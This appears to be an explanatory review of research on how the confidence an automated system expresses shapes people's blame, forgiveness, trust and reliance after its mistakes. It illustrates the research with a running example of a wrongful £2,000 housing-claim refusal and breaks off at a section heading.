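# How expressed confidence in automated decisions shapes blame, forgiveness and trust

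## Confidence, blame, forgiveness and trust: what they mean and how they are measured

Organisations use automated systems to decide claims, rank job applicants, suggest diagnoses and answer questions. Some of the results are wrong, and many come with a sign of how sure the system is, such as a percentage, a label like "high confidence" or an assured tone. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied how people respond when such a system errs, and whether the confidence expressed beforehand changes the response. They mostly look at blame, forgiveness, trust and reliance, but different studies often use the same word for different measures.

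Suppose a housing agency runs a software agent, a program that reads applications and acts on them. The agent refuses a £2,000 claim, and the refusal is marked "95% certain". A caseworker sees the result and lets it stand, and the claimant gets a letter. Two months later, a review finds that the agent misread a tenancy date and that the agency owed the claimant the full £2,000.

### Users and affected people

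The claimant here is the affected person, someone whose money, health, liberty or opportunities depend on an automated decision, whether or not they use the system. The caseworker is a user, someone who works with the system's output. The agency is the operator, the organisation that deploys the system and is responsible for its decisions. One person can hold two of these roles. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is both a user and an affected person.

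Most experiments give participants the role of the caseworker who uses the AI system, not the person the decision is about. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, observed that research on trust in AI has given users the most attention. For their own study, they interviewed seven people who had received AI-assisted decisions, five of them as job applicants. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which a person receives advice from an AI system and then makes the final decision. In 20 of them, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The participants acting as caseworkers are therefore mostly members of the public doing a task set for the experiment.

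It is risky to apply results from users to affected people. The caseworker can override the agent and loses nothing if it errs, while the claimant has no override and is £2,000 short. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks, that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who earned a qualification that gives access to better-paid work. Each worker then saw a "pass" or a "fail" that the researchers had assigned at random. Workers who passed rated the algorithm as fairer, and passing had a larger effect on ratings than learning that the algorithm's error rates were similar across demographic groups. The experiment measured perceived fairness, not blame, but it shows that a personal stake can affect judgement, which is a reason to doubt that a caseworker's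 reaction to a wrongful refusal predicts the claimant's.

Other experiments recruit observers, who read about a harm to somebody else. *The future of artificial intelligence at work* (2021), a review of reactions to automated decisions in the workplace, treats observers and the people targeted by decisions as separate groups. It warns that findings on both may not generalise, because so many studies rely on vignettes (short written scenarios). Researchers have a decent reason to use them, since few could ethically refuse someone a real £2,000. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a survey about automated decisions, used fictional scenarios to avoid distressing participants, many of whom had probably lived through such decisions about jobs, housing or health care. As a result, much of the evidence on "affected people" comes from people who are imagining the effect.

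### How sure the system sounds and how often it is right

Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty that a system's output conveys through a number, label, wording or tone. The housing agent expressed 95%. Expressed confidence may differ from the system's internal confidence, which *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) treats as the probability a language model assigns to its chosen answer, relative to the alternatives. People who read the answer normally see only the wording, which may not match that probability. For example, the housing agent might have assigned a probability of 0.70 to "not eligible" and then filled in a letter template that always prints "95% certain".

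A confident mistake is a wrong decision or answer stated with high confidence, and a hesitant mistake is one stated with low confidence. The £2,000 refusal is a confident mistake. If the letter had read "55% certain", it would have been a hesitant mistake regardless of the internal probability, because the claimant can react only to what is in the letter.

Two further terms describe how expressed confidence relates to the truth. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: in a calibrated system, statements made at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. (In this sense the word has nothing to do with unfair treatment.) A system can have either without the other. Take ten claims, and two systems that each decide eight of them correctly and two wrongly:

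| | Confidence on the eight right decisions | Confidence on the two wrong decisions | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 80% | perfect | none |
| System B | 99% | 95% | poor | perfect |

System A's confidence statements are accurate on average but don't help to find the two claimants whom the agency has wronged. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with the example of a confidence score that is 60% for every answer when 60% of the answers are right. System B gives both of its errors 95% and its correct decisions a higher number, so an agency that knew this pattern could send every 95% case to a caseworker. A claimant who receives only one letter cannot know the pattern and will take 95% as close to certainty.

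A common score for discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System B scores 1, and System A scores 0.5, the level expected by chance. Steyvers and colleagues used AUC to compare models' internal confidence with readers' judgments. They showed participants a question together with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), so the exact figures are out of date, but they show that a useful signal inside a system can fail to reach the person reading its output.

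One confident mistake is weak evidence of poor calibration, because checking calibration requires many cases with known outcomes. If the housing agent is perfectly calibrated and issues 1,000 refusals at 95% confidence, 50 of them are wrong, and each of those 50 claimants has a letter with "95% certain" printed on it.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) starts from John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they ask people about it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) used a single question, with answers from 0 ("No trust at all") to 6 ("Extreme trust"). Longer questionnaires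 combine the answers to several items, twelve in one widely known scale, so the score depends less on the wording of any one item.

Whom the question is about also matters. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a simulation of academic advising, measured trust separately for the human adviser, the AI assistant and the two as a team. A survey after the housing refusal would need separate questions about the agent, the caseworker and the agency.

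Reliance is what people do with a system's output. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the user's final decision matches the system's. It tends to overstate reliance, because a caseworker who would have refused a claim anyway still counts as agreeing when the system refuses it. To address this, researchers measure the switch rate. They record a first decision before showing the advice, then count how often people change that decision when the advice differs from it.

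Measures that involve money are more precise. An experimenter could offer the caseworker a bet that pays £1 if the refusal proves right and costs £9 if it proves wrong. A person who cares only about the average result will accept if they think the chance of its being right is above 90%. In a choice-of-forecaster design, participants choose whether their pay will depend on a person's predictions or an algorithm's. This is one way to detect algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where the algorithm is more accurate. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, Irlenbusch (2026) lists advice-taking, delegation and willingness to pay among the behaviours that economists record, and cautions that each can be interpreted only by considering the incentives people faced. Like many economists, Irlenbusch also uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance, so readers have to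 check what each study recorded before comparing studies.

Where the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the caseworker reads the file and estimates that the agency owes £1,500, then sees the agent's answer of £0 and settles on £600. The weight is (600 − 1,500) / (0 − 1,500) = 0.6, so the caseworker moved 60% of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it in full. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

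The weight also does not measure whether the advice was good. The agency actually owed £2,000, so by giving the advice a weight of 0.6, the caseworker moved away from the correct amount. Raees and Papangelis therefore separate reliance from appropriate reliance. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Researchers cannot distinguish either from sensible behaviour by the agreement rate or the switch rate.

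In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to play staff in a university support office. Each participant judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI system that was wrong in four of the cases, and then filled in a trust questionnaire. Reported trust correlated only weakly with how often participants agreed with the system (0.25), accounting for about 6% of the differences in agreement. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the system but relied on it no less. The decisions had no consequences for real students, and participants were not told after each case whether they had been correct, so the correlation describes trust before any known mistake. Even so, it is low enough that a trust rating is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

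Treating behaviour as a measure of trust has probably caused some confusion already. Scharowski and colleagues contrast two earlier experiments on explanations. In one, researchers counted how often people followed a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, called this trust, and found that explanations raised it. In the other, researchers used a survey scale to measure trust in an admissions algorithm and found that explanations had no effect. The results look contradictory only if we assume both experiments measured the same thing.

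Reliance takes a different form for claimants, who accept a refusal, appeal against it or apply again rather than weigh the agent's advice. A low appeal rate need not mean that claimants trust the agent. One AI practitioner told Vereschak and colleagues that people may follow a system because they "have no other solutions", and this seems at least as likely for someone with a refusal letter and no adviser.

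### Blame

Blame is the judgement that a person, organisation or machine is at fault for a harm. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, describe it as a moral judgement that draws on ideas about who acted, whether they acted intentionally and what they were obliged to do. Philosophers disagree about whether blame is primarily a judgement or an emotional response to ill will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the first view to Hieronymi and the second to Wallace. The distinction matters for surveys, because "How far is the agency at fault?" measures judgement and "How angry are you with the agency?" measures emotion. The answers may differ most for software, which has no ill will to resent.

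Researchers also have to decide whom to ask about. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 participants and found that people blamed AI systems, their designers and their users differently, which a single question about "the system" would not have shown.

Researchers can ask participants to rate each party's blame separately or to divide the fault between the parties. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans divide the fault as mock jurors. For each harm, the jurors first marked whether each party bore any legal fault, then split the fault in percentages among the victim, the organisation deploying the AI system, its user and the system itself. About 36% gave the AI system a share. Percentages suit a court, which has to apportion damages, but they cannot show how much blame there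 is in total. A mildly annoyed person and an outraged one could both assign 70% to the agency, 20% to the caseworker and 10% to the agent. Separate ratings are therefore needed to find out whether "95% certain" made the claimant blame everyone more.

Trust ratings cannot substitute for a measure of responsibility either. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* inferred from its trust judgements that people still held the human adviser responsible, but acknowledged that testing this would require measuring responsibility directly.

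### Forgiveness, and how the four come apart

Forgiveness is reduced resentment, or a return to using or accepting the system, after a known mistake. To measure reduced resentment, researchers need at least two ratings, for example one when the claimant learns of the mistake and one after the agency has apologised or paid. To measure return, they count the people who start using or accepting the system again.

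In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2024) measured whether people kept returning to an AI model, although they studied bias and not forgiveness. Participants played small-business owners applying for loans from a bank whose AI model made the decisions. Each began with 600 coins, paid 50 for every application and received 100 for every approval. After one compulsory application, they could stop or continue for up to nine more rounds. In three experiments with 1,497 people in total, participants rated the model as less fair when it was biased against their own group, but the bias did not change their willingness to keep applying, presumably because they could still win coins. Return to use is therefore doubtful evidence of forgiveness wherever people need what the system provides.

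The housing claim shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the agency pays the £2,000 and apologises. The claimant still blames the agency, because it sent out refusals based on a percentage that nobody had checked. She was very angry with the agent on the day she learned of the error, but she has since forgiven it because it misread a date and meant nothing by it. She trusts neither of them, since she expects the agent to misread dates again and the agency to let it. The following winter she applies through the same website, because the agency offers no other way to claim. If the agency looked only at how many applicants returned, it would conclude that the mistake had not harmed it.

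## Estimating how people will react to a machine's mistake

The best-known finding is that people who see an algorithm make a mistake abandon it more readily than they would a person. Several experiments support this, but the reaction depends a good deal on the kind of mistake and on what people expected. Before they see any mistake, people often prefer the algorithm to a person.

### Five experiments on watching an algorithm err

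Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In Study 1, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. They read facts about real business students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each had been, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions, which differed in what people saw during a practice stage:

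| Condition | Practice stage |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Human | 15 forecasts of their own, each followed by the right answer |
| Model | 15 forecasts by the model, each followed by the right answer |
| Model-and-human | Both sets of forecasts, with the right answers |

Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, with one choice covering all ten. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile earned them $1.

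The other studies varied this set-up. In Study 2, everyone saw both forecasters, and the researchers tried three payment rules. In Studies 3a and 3b, people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. In Study 4, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1, which removed any attachment to their own forecasts.

The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's when predicting students' success and 90–97% more when ranking states. Yet in all four studies that made this comparison, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing the human's forecasts did not significantly reduce bets on the human. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose the model less often than people who had never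 seen it perform, although in Study 3a this difference could have been due to chance.

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The model's forecasts came with no indication of how certain they were, so these experiments cannot show whether a mistake does less damage to people's confidence when the forecast is presented as uncertain. In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control condition and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Confidence in the human averaged 2.70 in the control condition and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own forecasts, and seeing those forecasts had no statistically significant effect. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where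 the human was a stranger.

Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. In Study 1 the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average, while answering "50th percentile" for every student would have been off by about 25, if the students were spread evenly. People were therefore right to think less of the model after watching it. Their only mistake was to bet on their own forecasts, which were off by about 27. The model's forecasts would have earned them just 40 cents more on average ($1.78 instead of $1.38), so we can't be sure that people would behave the same way with a month's rent at stake. But neither point explains the airline studies, where the model was good and people still turned against it.

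In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) studied how people used advice before and after the adviser made a mistake. According to Quartz, they asked 160 students to forecast hospital room scheduling, with advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a human specialist in managing operating rooms. At first, the students reported equal trust in both. After seven of the 14 rounds, the adviser gave them bad advice. Use of the computer's advice then fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the human's advice fell by only about 5%. Prahl and Van Swol did not find that people generally used human advice more, so the difference seems to have come from how the students reacted to the mistake.

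### Why the algorithm loses more

In Study 3b by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants in every condition thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction. This is evidence against psychologists' long-standing suspicion that people reject algorithms because they want perfect forecasts and think a person might make one but an algorithm is bound to err. Among participants who rated the model's chances of perfection higher than their own, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. A belief that humans are more likely to be perfect cannot explain this modest drop.

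People expected far too much of the model. Control participants in Study 3b thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. They expected 17 from themselves, when the true figure was 2. Participants who had watched only the model expected 15 from it and 9 from themselves, so they had apparently learned that the task was hard for anyone. However, they rated their confidence in the model clearly lower than control participants did, and their confidence in themselves almost the same.

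Another explanation is that people expect a person to learn from a mistake and an algorithm to repeat it. Participants surveyed by Dietvorst and colleagues rated humans as better than algorithms at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested remedies based on this belief in seven preregistered studies, with plans recorded in advance. Walsh's *Building Trust with the Algorithms in Our Lives* describes one in which participants chose between a psychologist and an algorithm to evaluate someone's personality. With no further information, 25% chose the algorithm. Among participants who saw records of both improving from 60% to 80% correct over a year, 66% chose it.

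That comparison does not isolate the effect of learning, because the second group also found out that the algorithm was as accurate as the psychologist. *Preventing algorithm aversion* tested a lighter intervention, a "learning" label. In five studies with 1,167 participants and money at stake, people used algorithms with the label more than those without it.

Operators should be cautious about adding a "learning" label, even if it attracts users. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that consumers were less forgiving of harm caused by a brand's algorithm if the algorithm used machine learning or had human traits. The label could therefore make users react worse to a harmful error. It could also be untrue. For example, an automated housing agent that will misread tenancy dates in the same way until a developer changes it should not carry the label.

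*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) proposes a third explanation, diminishing sensitivity to error. Each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. If a person's displeasure equals the square root of the error, an algorithm that is always off by 4 causes a displeasure of 2 every time. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but causes an average displeasure of only about 1.6, so this person would choose the human.

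In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people preferred forecasters whose performance varied more, other things being equal. People were also less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, reports that this held even when participants recognised that the algorithm was better on average. If so, better technology will not remove the reluctance, because no forecaster can always be exactly right about outcomes that are partly random.

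*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies that tested the idea further. In one, 501 people chose between a model's forecast and their own. For half of them, the model was always off by one. For the others, it was exactly right half the time and off by two otherwise. Both models had the same average error and would have earned the same bonus on average, and both beat almost every participant. Only 36% used the model that was always off by one, compared with 51% for the one that was sometimes exactly right. But people do not care only about perfect answers, since 92% in another study preferred a model that was always off by one to a model that was perfect in two cases out of ten and off by four or eight in the rest.

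Diminishing sensitivity explains why people like erratic forecasters, human or not. It fits the 2015 experiments less well, because the participants in Study 3b already thought the model had the better chance of a perfect answer. It also explains little about yes-or-no decisions, since a refusal can't be nearly right. It may matter more where a system calculates an amount. An agency that underpays everyone by £20 might annoy people more than one that usually pays the exact sum and is occasionally £200 out, although the people in these studies were choosing forecasts and didn't depend on the result for income.

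### What people think before they see a mistake

People may start out giving more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave participants identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could then revise their guess. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when the label credited an algorithm and 0.30 when it credited other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 and 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. When 119 researchers tried to predict the romantic-attraction result, they expected, on average, that people would give more weight to the human advice.

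These results are compatible with the 2015 experiments, because Logg and colleagues gave participants no information about past performance. They also reused the control version of the airline task from Study 3a, and 88% of participants chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% chose the algorithm's. So some apparent aversion to algorithms is probably attachment to one's own judgement.

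Expertise seems to strengthen that attachment. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 professionals in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the lay participants' when the advice came from an algorithm. An agency's experienced caseworkers might therefore discount the system's output long before they see it make a mistake.

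Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give a sense of the average response to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle et al., 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer research and found a mild aversion to AI, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual responses vary. If responses follow a bell curve, −0.21 means that a random person's response to AI will be less favourable than another's response to the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Aversion was weaker in more realistic studies. It has also declined over time, and for judgements of performance and competence it was close to zero in the most recent years covered. Older results may therefore overstate people's aversion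 to AI today.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) reviews 442 effect sizes from 163 studies and groups them by how people saw the task. Where people thought AI was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, they preferred AI (d = 0.27). Where either condition was missing, they preferred humans, and more strongly (d = −0.50). A housing agency could expect people to prefer AI for adding up rent payments, but a human for deciding whether a family's circumstances are exceptional.

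The two reviews have conflicting findings on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI in physical form, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that appreciation is stronger for robots than for intangible algorithms. The reviews sort their evidence differently, so both findings may be right for their own samples, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on any single subgroup result. More importantly for an operator, both reviews cover attitudes to AI in general, and their averages are a poor guide to how people react after a mistake.

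### Letting people adjust the output

Dietvorst and colleagues, who had earlier documented algorithm aversion, tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). An early version of the paper describes four experiments in which people could use a statistical model to make forecasts for money. In the first, 288 participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and were told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did.

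The amount of control people had over the forecasts made little difference to whether they chose the model. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5, and 68% for up to 2. People also moved the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those allowed 2 percentiles moved them by 1.33 on average. In a fourth experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts did not lose confidence in the model after learning of its errors, and they were more willing to continue using it.

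Limiting the size of each change people could make to the model's forecasts preserved accuracy better than limiting the number of changes. In the second experiment, participants who could change ten of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount chose the model just as often as those who could make small changes to all of them. But the first group made larger changes, and ended up no more accurate than people who could not adjust the forecasts at all.

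This remedy is for users, since a claimant who receives a refusal has nothing to adjust. The nearest equivalent for claimants might be a chance to correct the facts before the agency decides, but these experiments did not test that. The remedy improved forecasts because the model was more accurate than the participants, so with a worse model it could lead people to follow bad advice.

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion. It found an overall effect of 0.23, roughly the size of the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues report. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest two promising examples, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in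 more objective terms. Neither makes the algorithm more accurate, so here too an operator should first check that people would be right to rely on it.

### What predicts a strong reaction

The best predictor of how people will react is probably how obvious the mistake is. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. In four experiments, people were less likely to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes. Two of the experiments, one with a predictive model and one with a large language model, compared blatant mistakes with mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot, and the blatant ones reduced reliance more. Another directly replicated an influential earlier study, and the results suggest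 that blatant mistakes contributed to people's aversion to the algorithm in that study too.

In the two experiments that made the comparison, people avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally excuse human error. Perhaps people take any blatant mistake as evidence of incompetence, and the difference in how they react to humans and machines is larger when a mistake is open to interpretation. Greater expertise also weakened the reaction to the algorithm's blatant mistakes, possibly because people who understand the task can judge the rest of the algorithm's work, while novices can judge it only by the obvious error.

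The evidence is mixed on whether failing at an easy task is especially damaging. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system less accurate when it erred on easy tasks than when it erred on hard ones. It also reports a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. A price was drawn at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price, rather than their bid, to use the tool. Participants therefore had no reason to bid more or less than the chance was worth to them.

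The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and errors on hard ones ($0.25). Participants also reacted rather weakly to the number of errors. If they expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, and cared only about average winnings, they should have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. They therefore undervalued the tool most after one error and least after five. Part of the shortfall may be doubt about themselves, because they had to write the tool's instructions.

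A few differences could reconcile this result with the earlier work. Those studies measured what people believed about accuracy, while Anthis and colleagues measured what people would pay. On a separate questionnaire, participants' expectations of AI did fall slightly more after errors on easy diagrams. Participants also saw the percentage of errors in a summary, so they may have had less to infer from the type of error. Finally, both groups may have seen obvious mistakes, since a wrong diagram may be easy to spot whether it has three boxes or seven. An operator should therefore treat an easy task as a warning sign mainly when it makes the error easier to spot.

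High expectations predict people's reactions more consistently. The participants who thought a model would get 30 states right were bound to be disappointed by one that got 6. Chicago Booth describes another study in which people learned that an algorithm did not usually reach their performance goal, and then kept to their own forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. An operator that advertises its system as near-perfect encourages people to judge it against a target. Printing "95% certain" on a refusal may do the same, but that would need separate evidence.

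The default matters because a human alternative gives people someone to go back to. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested whether people judge an error by what they think is normal. In the first of two studies, 594 people read about a college that screened applications. Either a human officer or an algorithm had failed to pick out 16 of 30 students who later did not graduate. The researchers also told participants which of the two was the conventional method, in use for ten years and common elsewhere. Participants rated the seriousness of the error and their concern about continued use, and the researchers averaged the two ratings on a scale from 1 to 6:

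| | Algorithm erred | Human erred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are the convention | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms are the convention | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

The gap shrank by more than half, mostly because people judged the human more harshly. The algorithm's rating barely changed. As automated decisions become normal, their mistakes may therefore compare better with human ones without becoming much more acceptable. The participants were observers of a fictional case, and someone whose own application had been rejected might care less about what is conventional.

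By these tests, the housing agency should expect a strong reaction to the misread tenancy date. The claimant has the tenancy agreement and can see at once that the agent got the date wrong. She knows a caseworker could have read it correctly. If the agent had instead misjudged her irregular income, she might never have noticed, though it could have cost her the same £2,000. An agency that uses complaints to decide which errors to fix will tend to fix the ones people can see.

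## Working out who will be blamed

The housing claimant who spots the misread tenancy date could blame the agent, the caseworker who let the refusal stand, the agency that runs the service or the company that built the software. Experiments suggest that people mostly blame whoever seems to have been free to act differently, usually a person or an organisation. How sure the agent sounded matters because it affects what each party could have known.

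### What people consider when they assign blame

Psychologists' theories of blame differ in detail but share most of their ingredients. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, lists whether the wrongdoer could have acted differently, foresaw the consequences and broke a norm on purpose. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, add that people blame someone less when orders or a narrow role limited their options. With causation and the mental capacity to tell right from wrong, that makes five questions to ask about the housing refusal:

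| Question | Agent | Caseworker | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: did they contribute to the harm? | Yes, by misreading the date | Yes, by letting the refusal stand | Yes, by using the agent and sending the letter |
| Control: could they have acted differently? | Hardly, since it runs as its developer built it | Yes, given time to open the file | Yes, since it decides how much checking to pay for |
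| Foreseeability: could they have known? | Only in the sense that its internal confidence may have been low | It depends on what was on the screen | Yes for refusals in general, no for this one |
| Intention: did they mean the harm? | No | No | No, though it may have accepted some errors to save money |
| Capacity: can they tell right from wrong? | No, though some people treat it as if it could | Yes | Yes, through its staff |

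Expressed confidence mainly affects whether someone could have foreseen a mistake. A caseworker whose screen showed "55% certain" was warned that a mistake was quite possible, but would have had less reason to look further if it had shown "95% certain". The agency, however, handles many cases, so even if its agent is perfectly calibrated, it can foresee that some refusals at 95% will be wrong, though not which ones.

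Hospitals face the same problem. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), summarised by the University of Cambridge, Choi, Kim and colleagues studied how the public responds to a hospital after AI contributes to an injury. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* quotes their warning that diagnostic models may misinterpret images or rely on spurious patterns, which can delay care. A hospital that knows this can hardly call a missed diagnosis unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which patient it would affect.

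### When a person and a machine share a decision

When a person and a machine act independently, people seem to blame whichever broke the rules more. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which 628 participants read short scenarios about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two studies, participants blamed a party that violated a norm more than one that complied, and this effect did not differ between machines and humans. In the third, blame for one party reduced blame for the other, regardless of which was the machine.

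Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about cases where a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, people blamed the human more.

Office work is often closer to shared control, and Nyilasy and colleagues found a similar pattern in that setting. Their four studies, with 1,801 participants, were all set in a bank's lending team. In the first, 302 people imagined processing loans with either an AI system or a colleague. They then learned that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, but the audit didn't identify which member had caused it. They divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all their own). The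 average was 48 for people with an AI partner and 41 for people with a human one.

People working with the AI therefore still gave it slightly more than half of the responsibility. They just gave it less than they would have given a colleague. In a second study, 602 people judged an employee they had only read about, and the gap was about 12 points. It was similar whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely misnumbered their files. A fourth study, with 601 people, compared the two viewpoints directly:

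| Who judged | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| People imagining themselves in the team | 56 | 45 |
| People reading about someone else | 64 | 55 |

Nyilasy and colleagues think autonomy explains the gap, because people see the AI as following instructions and infer that the person had the choice. In the second study, they statistically linked 5.3 of the 12.2 points to participants' ratings of each partner's autonomy. But participants gave those ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted them to fit the responsibility they had already assigned. In the fourth study, beliefs about the AI's mental abilities did not explain the gap.

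The slider also had only two ends, so participants could not use it to blame the bank. The results suggest that a caseworker would take more of the blame when working with an agent than with a colleague, but they do not suggest that a claimant would blame the caseworker more than the agency.

People blame a person more for a machine's mistake when that person could have overridden the machine. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, compared autonomous machines that a person could take over with machines that nobody could. In one of its experiments, described in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly injured two drivers. Half learned that the car had a manual mode, which its owner had chosen not to use. They condemned the owner more and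 held the manufacturer less liable than the other half did, but they still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner.

The pattern was the same for a robot surgeon that cut a healthy artery, an AI radiologist that missed a tumour and a stock-picking robot that lost a widow's savings. In a later study, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, they saw its owner as more of a cause of the accident and more readily imagined that the owner could have prevented it. Telling them that the AI was less likely than a human to make a mistake did not remove the blame.

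People still want an override. When Arnestad and colleagues offered 97 Americans a choice of autonomous cars, most preferred one with a manual mode, even though it cost 10% more and the car drove better on its own. An agency could easily make the same choice for its caseworkers by adding an "override" button to their screens. If caseworkers have only 30 seconds per file, the button does little for claimants, but after a mistake it makes the caseworker look more to blame and the agency less.

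### Blaming the machine itself

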